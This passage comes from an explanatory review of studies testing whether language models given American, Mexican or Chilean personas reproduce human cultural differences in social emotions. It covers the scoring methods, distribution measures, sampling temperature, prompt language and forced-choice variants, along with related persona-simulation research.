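Bhattacharyya and colleagues score each model on how well it reproduces the human findings. A finding scores +1 if the model shows a statistically significant difference in the same direction, −1 if it shows one in the opposite direction, and 0 if there is no significant difference. The paper refers to nine findings but lists eight, so the highest possible score is 8. Two printed totals for the original prompts are also wrong. Phi's should be 0 instead of 2, and Qwen's should be 3 instead of 4. The table below uses totals recalculated from the individual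 findings.

| Model | Original prompts | Higher temperature | English prompts for every persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Phi-4 | 0 | −1 | 3 |
| Mistral 7B | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Qwen3 32B | 3 | 0 | 4 |

These scores record the direction of each difference but not its size. The statistical tests also treat 190 answers from one model as if they came from 190 people. When a model's answers hardly vary, even a tiny difference between personas becomes statistically significant.

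An earlier comparison, by Dudy and colleagues in 2024, also found only partial agreement between models and people. It examined how models represent differences between Americans and Japanese people in mixed emotions, such as feeling happy and uneasy at once. Kitayama and Salvador cite a study that found such a difference in people. Americans asked to describe happiness listed mostly pleasant features, while Japanese participants also mentioned that it attracts envy and doesn't last.

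### Measuring the distance between two sets of ratings

Two groups can have the same average rating and still answer very differently. Bhattacharyya and colleagues therefore compared whole distributions of ratings. They used the Mann–Whitney test to find out whether one set of ratings tends to be higher than another, and the Wasserstein distance to measure how far apart the two sets are. For a scale from 1 to 6, the distance is

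W = |F(1) − G(1)| + |F(2) − G(2)| + … + |F(5) − G(5)|,

where F(k) is the share of ratings in the first set that are k or lower, and G(k) is the same share in the second set. The result is the average number of points by which ratings would have to move to turn one set into the other.

Suppose half of a group rates its pride 3 and the other half rates it 5, while a model always answers 4. Both averages are 4, but the distance is 1, because every person's rating would have to move by one point to match the model's. In the formula, F(3) is 0.5 and G(3) is 0, while F(4) is 0.5 and G(4) is 1, so the differences add up to 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.

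### Nearly identical answers

To measure how widely the answers were spread over the scale, the researchers calculated the effective number of categories,

N = exp(−Σ p ln p),

where p is the share of answers at each point on the scale. N is 1 if every answer is the same and 6 if all six ratings are equally common. A model that answers 5 in 80% of cases and 4 in the other 20% has an N of about 1.6.

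The models' average N was 2.8 for the American persona, 3.3 for the Mexican and 3.2 for the Chilean, compared with 4.9, 5.3 and 5.3 for people. The models' figures may overstate how much their answers varied, because the calculation seems to combine the four situations. A model that always rated pride 6 after good news and 1 after bad news would have an N of 2 even though its repeated answers never varied.

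In one case, where the American persona had done badly on a test, every model gave all the pleasant social emotions the same rating in every run. People in the same situation expressed more closeness and friendliness than pride; someone who fails an exam might still be glad of their friends' company.

On average, the models' ratings also correlated more strongly with each other (0.72) than with people's (0.47). Part of the difference may be because people's answers vary more, which tends to lower a correlation.

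Raising the sampling temperature, T, is a common way to get more varied answers, because it makes a model pick less likely tokens more often. Sampling raises each token's probability to the power 1/T, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose that at a temperature of 1, a model answers 5 with 99% probability and 4 with 1%. At 1.5, the odds fall from 99:1 to about 21:1, so the model still answers 5 about 96% of the time.

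Higher temperatures made little difference to most of the models. Qwen was the main exception. Its N for the American persona rose by 3.4, making its answers roughly as spread out as people's, but its score for matching the human findings fell from 3 to 0. The researchers couldn't raise the temperature much further because most models became incoherent at 2.0.

The researchers acknowledge that the OpenAI model's temperature can't be changed, yet it scored one point lower in the temperature test than it did originally. The drop presumably reflects ordinary variation between runs, so one-point changes in the other models' scores may not mean much either.

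### English prompts and forced choices

When the researchers gave the Mexican and Chilean personas their instructions in English, all six scores rose, though Mistral's and Qwen's by only one point. GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek now rated the Latin American personas as more expressive overall than the American one, matching people's answers. Five models also moved closer to the human pattern, in which closeness and friendliness exceed pride and self-esteem by a wider margin among Latin Americans than among Americans.

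Bhattacharyya and colleagues suggest that the models have learned more about Latin American culture from English than from Spanish text. A simpler possibility is that the models use the scale differently in the two languages. In the original test, the American persona answered in English and the others in Spanish, so such a difference would look like a cultural one. English prompts removed that problem. The researchers didn't test the American persona with Spanish instructions, which would help separate the two explanations.

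The Spanish prompt is also clumsy. It switches between the informal and formal forms of "you", and its description of the persona could mean "he or she is a Mexican person", so some of the improvement may come from clearer instructions.

The researchers then replaced the ratings with forced choices. In one version, a model with a persona chose which of two emotions, one engaging and one disengaging, it would express more strongly. In another, a model without a persona chose whether an American or a Latin American would express an emotion more strongly.

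| Model | Engaging emotion chosen, Latin American personas | Engaging emotion chosen, American persona | Latin American chosen as more expressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 60.7% | 54.8% | 73.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 58.7% | 45.4% | 85.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 69.6% | 54.4% | 81.6% |
| Phi-4 | 63.0% | 63.5% | 53.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 63.0% | 57.0% | 14.2% |
| Qwen3 32B | 96.7% | 69.0% | 2.4% |

Bhattacharyya and colleagues count the American persona as wrong in every model except Gemini because the other five chose engaging emotions more than half the time. This standard is too strict because a forced choice records which emotion is stronger but not by how much, and the Americans' preference for disengaging emotions depended on the size of the gaps. A group that always chose whichever kind had the higher average in the human survey would choose engaging emotions about half the time. GPT and DeepSeek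 chose them around 55% of the time, which could be close to what people would do, but nobody gave people the forced-choice task.

Five of the six models chose engaging emotions less often with an American persona than with a Latin American one, which matches the direction of the difference between people in the two cultures. So most of the models seem to have learned something about how the two cultures differ, even though their ratings didn't show it.

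The researchers also credit the forced choices with helping most models recognise that Latin Americans are more expressive. But all the forced-choice prompts were in English, and prompting in English had already corrected this for GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek without forced choices. The forced choices helped only Phi, and barely. They made Mistral and Qwen, which had been right when they gave ratings, worse.

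### Why is the American persona so friendly?

The American persona was the one for which every model got the balance wrong. This doesn't fit a common explanation for cultural errors, that models do best on Western cultures because they learn mostly from Western text. But Western text could still have caused the error in another way. Kitayama and Salvador cite an analysis in which American social media was much more positive than Japanese social media. A model that learned from cheerful public posts might exaggerate how warm Americans say they would be among friends and family.

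The friendliness may also come from training as an assistant. Bhattacharyya and colleagues suggest that preference training rewards warm, positive signals towards the user, and that these carry over into the persona. Of the engaging emotions, the models expressed closeness most strongly and guilt or shame least, as might be expected of a friendly assistant. Post-training also removed much of the conflict from OLMo's stories. This explanation of the survey's results is untested, because all six models had been through post-training. Giving base models the same questions would be a good test, though they may struggle with the required format.

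Assistant training alone should make every persona friendlier, so it doesn't explain why the American persona was friendlier than the others. The difference in language probably explains much of the gap, since English prompts reduced or reversed it in most models. The personas' wording also differed, as the American prompt says the person is white and ethnically European American, while the Mexican and Chilean prompts give only nationality. Models may have learned to portray named racial groups cautiously, which could make the American persona friendlier.

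### Limits of the persona method

As in the GoEmotions study that asked each model 40 times, repeated answers from one model are a poor substitute for answers from a varied group of people. The model received the same short description of a person every time, and one real person who answered the same question 190 times would probably be quite consistent too. The models' uniformity is a problem for anyone who uses this method to simulate a population, but it doesn't show that the models can't represent differences between people.

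More detailed personas can produce more varied answers. Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas*, built personas from people's answers to questions about their values. They then calibrated the results to make them more varied without changing the estimated opinions. The spread of the simulated answers closely matched that of real ones, and the gap in accuracy between well-represented and poorly represented countries narrowed. They studied opinions, so it is unknown whether the method works for emotions.

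It may also help not to ask the model to play a part. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026) compares ways of asking models questions from the World Values Survey, an international survey of people's beliefs. Asking a model to forecast how people in a country would answer brought its answers closer to theirs more consistently than telling it to be someone from that country. This approach doesn't always work, since Mistral and Qwen did badly on the forced choice between an American and a Latin American, which was also a question about other people.

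The March 2026 study by Turdubaeva and Lee gives more evidence that a nationality in the prompt can have little effect. Six models labelled every event in a set of students' accounts of emotional events, answering as someone of each of 15 nationalities, for a total of 472,500 answers. The study tests recognition, but it separates the writer's country from the reader's, which most studies combine.

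GPT-4o's accuracy was 18 percentage points higher for events from Malawi than for events from China, but its average accuracy stayed between 72% and 75% whichever nationality it was told to adopt. Adopting the writer's own nationality didn't always give the highest accuracy. Mistral's accuracy on the Chinese events was 45% when it answered as a Chinese person and 48% when it answered as a Brazilian.

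The writer's country may matter for reasons other than culture. The events had been translated into English, and students in some countries may have written shorter or vaguer descriptions. The mix of emotions can't be the reason, because it was the same for every country: Turdubaeva and Lee used 50 events for each of the seven emotions.

The personas could also have changed individual answers without changing the averages, if they turned as many right answers wrong as wrong answers right. The prompt asked what the persona would feel, and a Swede might reasonably feel something different about an event in Zambia. The models chose shame more often when answering as Chinese people, which suggests that such shifts occurred. They also frequently confused shame with guilt, whichever nationality they were given. That confusion would barely matter in the survey of social emotions, because both emotions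 count as engaging. But a chatbot comforting someone would need to tell them apart. A person who feels guilty about a mistake may want help putting it right, while a person who feels ashamed may first need to hear that the mistake doesn't make them a bad person.
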